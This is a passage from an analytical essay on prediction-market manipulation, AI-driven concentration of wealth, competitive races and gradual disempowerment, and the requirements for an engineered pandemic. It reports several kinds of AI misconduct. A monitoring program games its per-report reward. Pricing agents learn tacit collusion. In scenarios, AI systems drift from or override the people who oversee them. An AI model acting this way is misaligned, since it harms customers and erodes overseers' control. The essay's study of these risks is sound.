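The commercial prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket have since grown large enough to provide real cases, including one in Paris that resembles the engineer's sabotage. On the evening of 15 April 2026, the temperature at a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport rose from 16.1 to 22.2 °C in half an hour and was back at 16.1 half an hour later, according to Antena 3's *Anchetă în Franța*, which relays a New York Times report. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that a Polymarket trader had bet 119 dollars that Paris would pass roughly 18 °C that day and made a profit of 21,398 dollars. Those figures imply that each contract cost about half a cent.

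No other weather station in the area recorded the rise. The same sensor's reading had also jumped on 6 April, and Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that betting was more than double the usual level on both days. The French weather service complained to the police about possible tampering. Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* reported that the sensor stood beside a public road, behind a barrier one metre high. Tampering was strongly suspected, but the police had arrested nobody when Clubic published in late April.

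If somebody did heat the sensor, he changed the number that settled the bet, which is often much easier than changing the event being bet on. Airports use the same readings to calculate take-off distances and decide whether to de-ice aircraft, so he may have put passengers at some risk for about 21,000 dollars. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, but Clubic pointed out that it still relied on a single reading.

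In the other well-documented case, the trader could openly influence the event. George Santos, a former US congressman, bet on whether he would attend the president's State of the Union address in February 2026. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) describes how he bought "yes" contracts, asked his followers on social media which suit he should wear, and sold when the price rose. He later posted a video insisting that he would attend, and began buying "no" contracts about 40 minutes later. On the day of the address, he posted that he was watching from an airport, and sold those contracts at a profit too. It is unclear whether the bets affected his decision to attend, and he mainly manipulated other people's expectations.

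The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States, made Santos repay about 17,500 dollars in profit and pay an equal penalty. It was the agency's first manipulation case in a prediction market. His lawyer said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the Washington Examiner's *George Santos pays $35,000 to settle suspicious Kalshi trades*. A penalty equal to the profit deters only people who think they have at least an even chance of getting caught. But Kalshi also banned him for life and fined him 71,356 dollars, as the Washington Examiner's *Kalshi bans George Santos for life* reported. If he has to pay that on top of the settlement, the same scheme stops being profitable on average once the chance of getting caught reaches about one in six.

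Kalshi's rules forbid anyone with any influence over an event to trade on it, whether or not they use that influence. It fined a candidate for governor of California under this rule for betting on his own candidacy in May 2025. According to the CFTC's account, reprinted by Mondo Visione, his profit was $246.36 and the penalty was a further $2,000. A small bet on himself hardly changes a candidate's incentives, because he already wants to win, but a large bet against himself would give him a reason to lose.

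Most of the cases that have made headlines are insider trading. US prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier, with using secret information to win more than $400,000 by betting that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would lose power. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Bad Bets* (2026), the CFTC alleges that he helped plan and carry out the operation that captured Maduro. Nobody has claimed that he caused the operation in order to win, and his superiors would presumably have gone ahead without him. But a soldier who has bet on an operation has a reason to want it to happen, and that could bias his advice.

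### Detection and regulation

Detection seems to work better on exchanges that know their customers. Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that in October 2026 Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary. Polymarket took credit for identifying Van Dyke, but Popular Information's *Polymarket celebrates insider trading scandal* disputes this, since the indictment credits press and social media reports of unusual trading. It also argues that a more careful person might have escaped notice. We can't estimate the detection rate from such cases, because nobody knows how many insider traders went undetected.

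The CFTC has meanwhile tightened its approach. In March 2026 it asked exchanges to consult it before opening markets that might be easy to manipulate, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026). US law already lets it ban contracts on terrorism, assassination and war that it finds contrary to the public interest, and in June it proposed new rules for those decisions. Manatt's *CFTC Defines the Rules of the Road for Prediction Markets* explains that the agency is more suspicious of narrow events that someone can control, such as a player's injury, than of broad ones, such as who wins the World Cup. In July, CFTC staff told exchanges to submit contracts so that the agency can assess each source of settlement data separately, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. That advice is relevant to the Paris case, but the bet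 took place on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which the CFTC does not regulate.

### Markets run by learning agents

*The Market Is the Reward* would bar markets run partly by AI agents from listing contracts that encourage harm or give people a reason to cause the event being bet on. The rule is sensible but hard to apply. An exchange would easily spot the danger in a contract on an assassination, but it could miss the incentive to interfere in a contract that looks harmless, such as one on tomorrow's temperature in Paris.

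Making markets better at gathering information could also worsen the problem by making sabotage more profitable. In the paper's simulation, AI agents and simpler programs traded contracts on whether data sets would come out by a certain date. Of the improvements tried first, making it easy to trade at a fair price raised the market's overall score by 0.37, compared with 0.09 for better information. But thin trading is one of the main things that keep the engineer from buying 100,000 cheap contracts, and easier trading would weaken that obstacle.

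The simulation could not test the rule, because the computer fixed the chance and outcome of every release in advance and no trader could hasten or delay one. The paper describes its safeguards as commitments, not evidence of safety. One of its results illustrates the general danger. When the designers paid a monitoring program for each report it posted, the program filled the record with repeats, and the number of contracts settled wrongly rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world. The paper states that this result was largely built into the model, so it is more an illustration than a finding. Still, an agent that learns only from trading profits and can act outside the market would have the same incentive as the engineer, and perhaps less moral restraint.

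### When capital replaces labour

Wealth can also collect in few hands, a kind of concentration that has little to do with prediction markets. The argument here starts from the difficulty of buying talent with money. A rich person has to recognise able people, who are scarce, and the best of them often care about something other than pay. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and had plenty of money for it, yet SpaceX got far ahead.

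Suppose AI could do nearly all the work that people now do for pay. Anyone who could afford the computers could then run as many copies of an excellent engineer as they liked. The copies would have no careers or causes of their own, though their developers might have trained them to refuse some jobs. Capital could then replace labour, and its owners would need very few people to agree with them. Everyone else would lose the bargaining power of being able to stop work, even if no employer had monopsony power.

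The Intelligence Curse, an online essay series, extends the argument to governments. It is named after the resource curse, the tendency of some governments funded by oil or minerals to neglect their citizens, whose work they don't need. A government funded by the output of AI might do the same. (Writers on gradual disempowerment fear a similar loss of human influence across all institutions.) In the United States, income taxes provided 48 per cent of federal revenue in 2023 and payroll taxes another 36 per cent, according to Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism*. Some income tax comes from investments, so jobs account for less than the combined 84 per cent, but the government clearly depends on people having jobs. The resource curse is only a tendency, though. Norway already had a strong democracy when it found oil, and it has spent the money largely on its citizens.

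Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies, thinks this could happen without malicious people or faulty machines. His example, taken from the political theorist Langdon Winner, is the mechanical tomato harvester. It worked very well, but only large growers could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared, without anyone having to plan it. But the harvester still needed people to drive it and growers to own it, and consumers presumably gained from cheaper tomatoes. It is a better example of concentration within an industry than of labour losing its value altogether.

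### Replies from economists

Much depends on how easily firms can replace workers with capital, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income changes in proportion to

(*K*/*L*)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. Suppose workers receive 60 per cent of income, and then the amount of capital quadruples. If σ is 2, workers' share falls to 43 per cent. If σ is 0.5, it rises to 86 per cent, because machines have become plentiful and the workers they need have not. Gechert and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (2022), pooled the published estimates and arrived at about 0.3 after correcting for publication bias and other problems. On that figure, more capital is good for workers.

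But these estimates are based on machines that needed people to operate them, and the argument about AI is that σ will rise. Aghion, Jones and Jones also reply to this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). If production needs a hundred tasks and machines do 99 of them for almost nothing, most spending may go to the hundredth, and the people who do it could still earn a large share of income. This protects workers only as long as there is an essential task that machines can't do. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether AI will eventually do everything, and less about economics.

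Other economists stress that technology creates new work. *New Frontiers* (Autor and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Butterick answers that the new jobs may pay less, and that somebody has to bear the cost of changing careers. He quotes the economist Carl Benedikt Frey's remark that the short run, in which people adjust, can last a lifetime.

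The Intelligence Curse predicts that people will stay economically useful for at least a few years. It relied partly on tests by METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. It calculated that AI would take almost seven years to manage month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability. That now looks slow, because in May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months, compared with about every seven in METR's original trend. At that rate, the same progress would take roughly four years. However, METR mostly tests well-defined software tasks, and many jobs are messier.

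### Labour's share and the AI companies

Workers' share of income has fallen, as would be expected if capital were already replacing labour on a large scale, but most of the fall came too early for AI to have caused it. The International Labour Organization estimated labour's share of world income at 52.4 per cent in 2024, 1.6 percentage points less than in 2004. In the American business sector outside farming, it was about 54 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to official figures. That was the lowest since 1947, but much of the decline happened in the 2000s. Economists have blamed cheaper machinery, the movement of production abroad, and the growth of very large firms that pay out less of their revenue in wages. A further drop in the late 2020s would be better evidence that AI is replacing labour, particularly if the drop were largest in the industries that use AI most.

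Investment in AI is concentrated in a few companies, and few others could spend as much. Butterick cites a Washington Post estimate of 700 billion dollars in AI capital spending for 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about 725 billion dollars of capital spending of all kinds that year, 77 per cent more than the year before.

A few companies are spending heavily on AI, but they may not keep the gains. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of AI about as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from 20 dollars per million tokens (fragments of text) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Some of the fall came from better technology, but companies without competitors would have had little reason to pass the savings on. Several firms also publish models that anyone can download.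 So far, a few companies own most of the new data centres, while customers get much of the benefit. Customers could get less of it if most of the competitors went bankrupt or merged.

### Which kind of concentration matters for catastrophe

A prediction market creates a direct incentive to do harm, but the incentive is weak for harm on the scale of a pandemic. An attacker would have to be willing to kill millions of people for money, find enough traders to bet against him, survive, and collect his winnings from an exchange with strong reason to try to identify him. He could make far more by betting against the stock market, since American shares lost about a third of their value in early 2020, so banning pandemic contracts would remove little of the incentive. Smaller sabotage is more likely, and it can do more damage than the trader expects. Tampering with an airport's instruments, for example,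 could easily do so.

Wealth affects what people can do more than what they want to do. A rich person with capable AI would need fewer helpers, so fewer people would have the chance to refuse. But very rich people are few and conspicuous, and they have a lot to lose. A small group with murderous aims would benefit more from AI that was cheap and available to everyone than from AI concentrated in a few hands.

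The Intelligence Curse recommends spreading AI widely so that no small group can dominate, but accepts that this could also help people who want to cause havoc. It also argues that a disaster such as an engineered pandemic, or even the fear of one, would lead governments to take central control of the technology. Concentrated power might therefore be a result of catastrophe as well as a cause. The paper proposes building defences early, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring sewage for new diseases, so that governments have less reason to centralise control.

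Private buyers pay for too little of that kind of protection, so governments have to provide most of the money. A government that no longer needed healthy workers would have one less reason to pay. This may be the most plausible way for concentrated wealth to make a pandemic worse, but it is speculative, and there is some evidence against it. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have long relied largely on oil and gas revenue, and both spend heavily on their citizens' health.

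## Competition that no participant can stop

Great wealth lets a few people act without anyone's permission. Competition can take that freedom away, even from people who run large companies. A manager may want to be careful and still conclude, correctly, that caution would cost the company more than it saved.

### Ten firms and a safeguard

Suppose ten firms each run a safeguard that costs 2 a year. A firm that drops it saves the 2 but adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident that costs 1,000, split equally among all ten firms. The extra risk costs 10 on average, but the firm that created it bears only 1, so it gains 1 by dropping the safeguard. The other nine can do the same calculation, and when all ten have dropped the safeguard, each saves 2 and bears an expected loss of about 10.

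| | The other nine keep theirs | The other nine drop theirs |
|---|---|---|
| A firm keeps its safeguard | 0 | −9 |
| A firm drops its safeguard | +1 | −8 |

A firm is better off by 1 if it drops the safeguard, whatever the others do. Nobody in this example is greedy or badly informed, and even a manager who knew every number in the table would make the same choice and regret the result.

Competitive pressure is what a participant loses by being more careful than its rivals. Here that loss is only the cost of the safeguard, but in a real market a careful firm may also lose customers to cheaper rivals, so the pressure can be much greater.

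The result depends on the number of firms. With only four, each would bear 2.5 of the 10 and would keep its safeguard even without an agreement. Small agreements can also help. If three of the ten firms commit to keeping the safeguard, each pays 2 and avoids 3, so the agreement benefits its members even if the other seven ignore it. But each member would do better still if it left and the other two stayed.

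### Liability and common rules

Liability changes the choice by making the firm that causes an accident pay for all of it. Dropping the safeguard then costs a firm 10 on average and saves it 2, so every firm keeps it. However, a firm with assets of only 150 can't pay more than that, so its expected cost is 1.5, less than the 2 it saves, and it drops the safeguard. Liability also fails if courts can identify the culprit only one time in ten and the firms share the loss as before the other nine times. The expected cost is then 1.9, still slightly less than the saving.

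A common rule applies before an accident, so it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay for the damage. An inspector who always caught a missing safeguard could enforce the rule with any fine above 1, though the fine would have to be larger if he missed some. All ten firms should welcome the rule, since each would give up 2 to avoid about 10.

They would not welcome it if outsiders bore most of the harm. If outsiders bear 90 per cent of the loss and all ten firms drop the safeguard, each firm saves 2 and bears only about 1. The industry as a whole gains, so its members will not agree to protect anyone else. An engineered pandemic would be an example.

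### The production web

Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* extends this kind of problem to the whole economy. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever participants carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and he catches up. Different people may lead at different times, and the group still arrives. It can even be easier to persuade everyone to eat somewhere else than to get one person to leave the group.

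His main story is about a "production web". Companies buy software that advises managers, and it works so well that it replaces most of them. Companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Later versions replace engineers too. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. Goods become very cheap, which pleases customers and makes it hard to prove in court that the companies have harmed anyone. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies then gradually use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

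Critch tells the story again with the engineers losing their jobs before the managers. In another version, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract business, and the stricter ones have to follow or fall behind. All the versions end in human extinction. Critch concludes that preventing one step or fixing one company would not be enough, because competitive pressure would produce the same result in another way. He recommends reducing that pressure as well as making each AI system safer. He doesn't think every process of this kind is harmful, and he supports a proposal for private regulators to compete at controlling AI risks.

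The stories explain the idea well, but they are weak evidence for it. Critch wrote all the endings, so their agreement doesn't show that real economies would end the same way. One reader who greatly admired the essay still objected that it assumes firms always adopt the most efficient method. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes rebel.

### Would aligned AI still serve its owners?

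Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a deeper objection in the discussion below the essay. He asked why a company run by an AI system aligned with its owners, meaning one that does what they want, would pursue production for its own sake. Competition may force companies to produce and invest a great deal, but it doesn't determine what the owners do with the proceeds. If drinking water were running out, an aligned automated chief executive would know that its shareholders needed water and would secure some for them, or at least warn the board. If it did neither, the disaster came from a misaligned machine, and better alignment would have prevented it.

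Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his version, the automated chief executive begins by meeting the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to hold fewer. It warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Small errors can also build up. If each decision preserved 99.99 per cent of what the owners wanted, and the losses compounded, almost nothing would remain after a million decisions.

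Christiano was not persuaded. He thought a system that keeps its owners happy while leading them to their deaths is plainly misaligned, and is exactly what alignment research tries to prevent.

In the ten-firm example, both are partly right. A perfectly loyal AI adviser would tell its firm to drop the safeguard, because dropping it gains the firm 1. Loyalty to each owner therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for all of them. But the adviser would also point out that all ten firms are heading for a loss of 8 each, which a common rule would prevent. The disagreement is then mostly about whether well-advised people could agree on such a rule in time.

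Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought they could. He pointed out that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than 40 trillion dollars of a world economy of about 130 trillion, and China another 14 trillion. That is few enough parties to bargain, and governments have regulated companies over threats much smaller than extinction. Critch still saw at least a 10 per cent chance this century that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 per cent. Both numbers are personal judgments, and nobody has the data to calculate them.

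### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar worry in more detail. It argues that many small improvements in AI could make people permanently lose influence over society, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. According to the paper, the economy, culture and the state serve human interests fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and because these systems need people to work at all. Kulveit and colleagues consider the second reason more important and easier to overlook.

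The economy depends on people as workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and labour receives about 60 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share as remarkably stable for over a century, which is a little too strong given its fall since the early 2000s. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because she earns money herself. If AI replaced most workers, people would earn and spend much less, and companies would have less reason to supply what they want.

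Culture depends on people to carry it, so an ideology that ruins the communities that believe in it tends to die out with them, even if it can spread widely first. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without any human believers. The paper gives one early and mostly harmless example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. People posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of instructions could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

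States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police who could refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helps to explain why governments educate their citizens and give them rights. They fear that a state funded by AI would neglect its citizens, a concern The Intelligence Curse also raises. They add that a state policed by machines would no longer have to worry about officers refusing orders.

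Competitive pressure drives the change in all three. A company that requires human approval for each decision is slower than one that doesn't, and the same is true of a government facing a foreign rival. The law adds to the pressure, because an employer owes wages, payroll taxes and safe conditions to a human worker and almost nothing to a program. Expectations add to it too. Students who think AI will soon do a job have less reason to train for it, so employers find fewer skilled people and turn to AI sooner.

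Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another moves the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed the AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state depended less on them, so their livelihoods would rest on the government's goodwill. Companies can also use their wealth to change policy and opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. The result might be mild, with people living comfortably but deciding little, or so severe that they could not afford land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

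### What the critics dispute

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes an argument about mechanisms but does not estimate how likely the outcome is. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that catastrophes of this type are about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also objects that handing decisions to AI need not be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might give them more real control over their circumstances. If the process is gradual, people may also have time to notice problems and respond.

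Other critics doubt that powerful people would let it happen. Shareholders, board members and politicians usually want to keep their power. They could ask an honest AI adviser whether a proposed change would leave them powerless, and vote against it if so. On this view, selfishness is enough to keep some people in charge, even if they don't cooperate with each other. Everyone else would still be at risk, since concentrating power in a few people is also dangerous.

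A defender of the paper replied by imagining two rival teams of people and AI. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The other asks for the same thing but insists that its people stay in charge. If the stronger team always eliminates the weaker one, the careful team loses. A critic asked why only one team should survive. This seems to me the weak point of the model, because in most markets a slightly slower firm earns less but stays in business. The argument holds only if keeping people in charge makes a team much weaker, or if the competition is unusually ruthless.

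*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* concludes that giving everyone a loyal AI representative would help somewhat, but that states and corporations would still be strategic actors with goals of their own. For example, a person with an adviser as good as the tax office's would still have to deal with the tax office.

Researchers also disagree about how the process would begin and what would drive it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects workers to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI, so a long technical slowdown would weaken them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that disempowerment may not require competition. A single AI system with the correct goal of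 promoting human welfare could take away people's power to overrule it, because doing so would sacrifice very little welfare. If that is right, ending the race between companies would remove only one cause of disempowerment.

### Prices that nobody agreed on

Actual cases of harm that nobody planned are much smaller than these scenarios, and the best-studied one concerns prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market in which two simple learning programs repeatedly set prices. Each program saw the latest prices and learned by trial and error which responses earned the most profit. The programs could not send each other messages, and nobody told them to cooperate.

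In the basic version, each product cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would have produced a price of about 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged about 1.92. The programs usually settled in between, earning roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, as a human cartel does to punish a member who cheats, and over the next few rounds both returned to the high price.

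The programs took about 850,000 rounds to learn this in one typical setting. A shop that changed its prices once an hour would need 97 years, although it could train the program in a simulation first. High prices were harder to sustain with more firms. The share of the extra profit fell from about 85 per cent with two programs to 56 per cent with four.

Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave a similar pricing task to agents based on GPT-4, a 2023 model. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on prices, which were lower when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales. A seller could therefore raise prices with a harmless-looking sentence without intending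 to collude.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. In places with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only where all of them appeared to have adopted the software. The researchers had to infer which stations used it from changes in how they set prices, so the evidence is indirect.

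These findings are strong evidence that programs can harm people without anyone planning it, but the harm is far from catastrophic. Customers pay too much, but the authorities can see the prices, and a court or a new competitor can bring them down. The findings are also an awkward example of competition that no one can stop, since the programs learned to stop competing. Each kept its price high because the other would retaliate against a cut. Ten firms that met every year could protect a safeguard in the same way, as long as each could see whether the others had kept theirs.

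### The flash crash of May 2010

The crash of 6 May 2010 is a better example of a failure that spreads. That afternoon, American share prices fell several per cent in a few minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. A report by the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, traced the start to an investment fund that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The fund used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

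High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Other buyers withdrew. Some shares briefly traded for a cent, and others for 100,000 dollars.

Almost every program did roughly what its owner had designed it to do. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later admitted placing fake orders that day. Researchers still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash, but neither he nor the fund was trying to cause it.

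An automatic rule halted trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most abnormal trades. The crash shows how quickly harmless parts can combine into a harmful whole, and how much a simple rule can help if it applies to everybody. Critch's essay imagines a "flash war", in which a faulty warning system sets off automatic retaliation between two countries. Nobody could reverse the results of such a war, or the deaths in a pandemic, and a virus keeps spreading while people check the data.

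### The AI companies slow down

The companies that build AI are the most direct test of whether rivals can restrain themselves. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is a lot when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

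On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that stopping the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September to work on safety had hurt its competitive position, according to the Chinese business news report *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (Yicai, 2026).

Both companies therefore did something that the ten firms never do, which is good evidence that companies can resist competitive pressure. But the evidence comes mostly from the companies' own accounts, and the pauses were short. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, which made up for part of the delay. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to areas such as safety and security, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress by January was too slow.

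The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic's share price. A longer Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, reports that the shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. A broker recommended the shares that day and a major index added them, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay.

Neither company expects voluntary restraint to be enough. Amodei wants a federal law that would let a regulator block dangerous models. He also suggests making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raising that limit as safety methods improve. Its researchers want common rules because careful companies would otherwise lose to reckless ones, which is the same problem the ten firms face.

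An agreement between the companies faces two further obstacles. Competition law may treat a joint slowdown as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. The companies also need a way to check on one another. OpenAI suggested tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so a company might exceed an agreed limit without its rivals noticing.

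The companies may have less flattering reasons for their caution. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether the September calls were a safety pause or a strategic retreat. Each new model costs more than the last, so a slower race would save the leading companies a great deal of money. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, had already accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would hold back its competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks this unlikely, because businesses usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, whereas AI has become a prominent political issue. If slowing down is profitable, the companies' restraint may last longer, but it will be weaker evidence of what they would give up for safety.

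An American law would also have limits, because it would not bind companies in China, and President Trump has been sceptical of calls to slow down. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, American companies could probably slow down together for a few months and keep their lead, but a much longer slowdown would need China's agreement or a willingness to fall behind.

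## Whether this makes an engineered pandemic more likely

A slower race between AI companies would limit what their models can do, but causing a pandemic takes more than a capable model. An engineered pandemic could begin with someone who wants to cause one and finds the necessary help, or with a laboratory that means no harm but creates a dangerous pathogen during its research and lets it escape. An attacker has to work in secret and may fail if anyone he relies on talks, whereas a laboratory can work openly, with public money and respect. Work platforms and AI agents might increase the risk of an attack or an accident without increasing the risk of the other, so each needs its own evidence.

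### Five requirements at once

Suppose an attacker needs all five of the following to succeed: premises and ordinary equipment, materials that sellers restrict, skilled people, a way to find and correct mistakes, and secrecy for as long as the work takes. If he has a probability of 0.3 of securing each one, and the five are independent, his chance of securing them all is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, which is roughly one in 400.

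If a tool raises one of these probabilities to 0.6, his overall chance doubles, but only to about one in 200. If it raises all five to 0.6, his chance goes up 32 times, to about one in 13. So a chatbot that only explained laboratory work would add much less danger than a system that also found staff, supervised them and kept them from learning the purpose. This is the best reason to worry about collective human-machine intelligence as a whole, and not just about the information a model provides.

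The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones, and independence is doubtful because a group that is good at one of these things is probably good at others. Suppose that one group in ten is very capable and has a 0.9 chance of meeting each requirement, while the other nine have a chance of about 0.23. The average is still 0.3, but the chance that a randomly chosen group meets all five is about 6 per cent, nearly all of it from the capable groups. That is roughly 25 times the earlier figure.

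The requirements can also conflict, because every extra helper is another person who may talk. If each helper has a 2 per cent chance of alerting the police, a project with fifty helpers has about a 36 per cent chance of staying secret, and one with ten helpers has about an 82 per cent chance. An AI agent that replaced forty people would therefore help with secrecy as well as skill, unless the company running it noticed what its customer was doing.

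Blocking one essential step lowers the risk from that route. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that one must still look for other routes before claiming that the overall risk is lower.

All this arithmetic could become useless if someone discovered a "recipe for ruin". Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses the phrase for a simple, cheap set of instructions that a small group with a typical education could follow to do catastrophic damage. An attacker with such a recipe would hardly need skilled people or much of an organisation. Nielsen writes that nobody knows one today. He expects that someone will eventually find one, and sooner with very capable AI, but he presents this as an opinion and doesn't argue for it in detail.

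### What Aum Shinrikyo could not buy

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had more of what money can buy than most attackers do. In the early 1990s it had about 10,000 followers in Japan, many more in Russia, and assets that most estimates put in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Some members had scientific degrees. Nielsen describes it as a doomsday cult that wanted weapons able to kill nearly everyone. It tried several times to spread disease, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. It then turned to a chemical weapon and killed more than a dozen people in an attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

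Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the group for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), the most detailed account of why its biological work failed. They found that the group's strict hierarchy made the programme easy to start and fund, but distorted members' judgment of whether it was working. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley places more emphasis on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by working beside someone who already has it. A rich group can buy textbooks and equipment, but its members still need years of working together to gain that skill. She also argues that people can't learn much from one another when secrecy keeps them from discussing their work.

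Aum Shinrikyo kept its secret for years, partly because the Japanese police were slow to investigate a religious organisation. Its failure is therefore poor evidence that the police would catch such a group in time, but better evidence that money and determination are not enough to succeed.

| Requirement | Can money buy it? | What AI agents or platforms might change |
|---|---|---|
| Premises and ordinary equipment | Mostly | Little, since these were already for sale |
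| Restricted materials | Not from a seller who checks the buyer | Little, as long as sellers keep checking |
| Skilled people | Some, but few would knowingly help with mass murder | A buyer might need fewer of them or hide the purpose |
| Correcting mistakes | Hardly | A program might report a failure that a frightened subordinate would conceal |
| Secrecy | Hardly, and more staff make it harder | Fewer people would know, but companies would hold more records |

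I find the row on correcting mistakes the most worrying, because Aum Shinrikyo's weakness was partly social. A leader who punishes people for bringing him bad news may still believe it when it comes from a machine. But the machine would have to be right, and it would have to help with a project whose purpose it might well recognise.

### The Soviet programme

Soviet leaders staffed their biological weapons programme in a way that no private group could, because the state could train scientists for the work, assign them to it and forbid them to talk about it. The programme was the largest of its kind in history, and it grew quickly in the 1970s even though the country had signed a treaty banning such weapons. The highest estimates put its peak staff at about 60,000, across dozens of sites. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas recount its history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*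 (2012).

The Soviet government took the problem seriously and could spend almost without limit, and it thought it needed large, permanent institutions, for which online hiring is a poor substitute. An attacker wouldn't necessarily need 60,000 people, because Soviet planners were preparing for a world war and wanted large stocks of many weapons.

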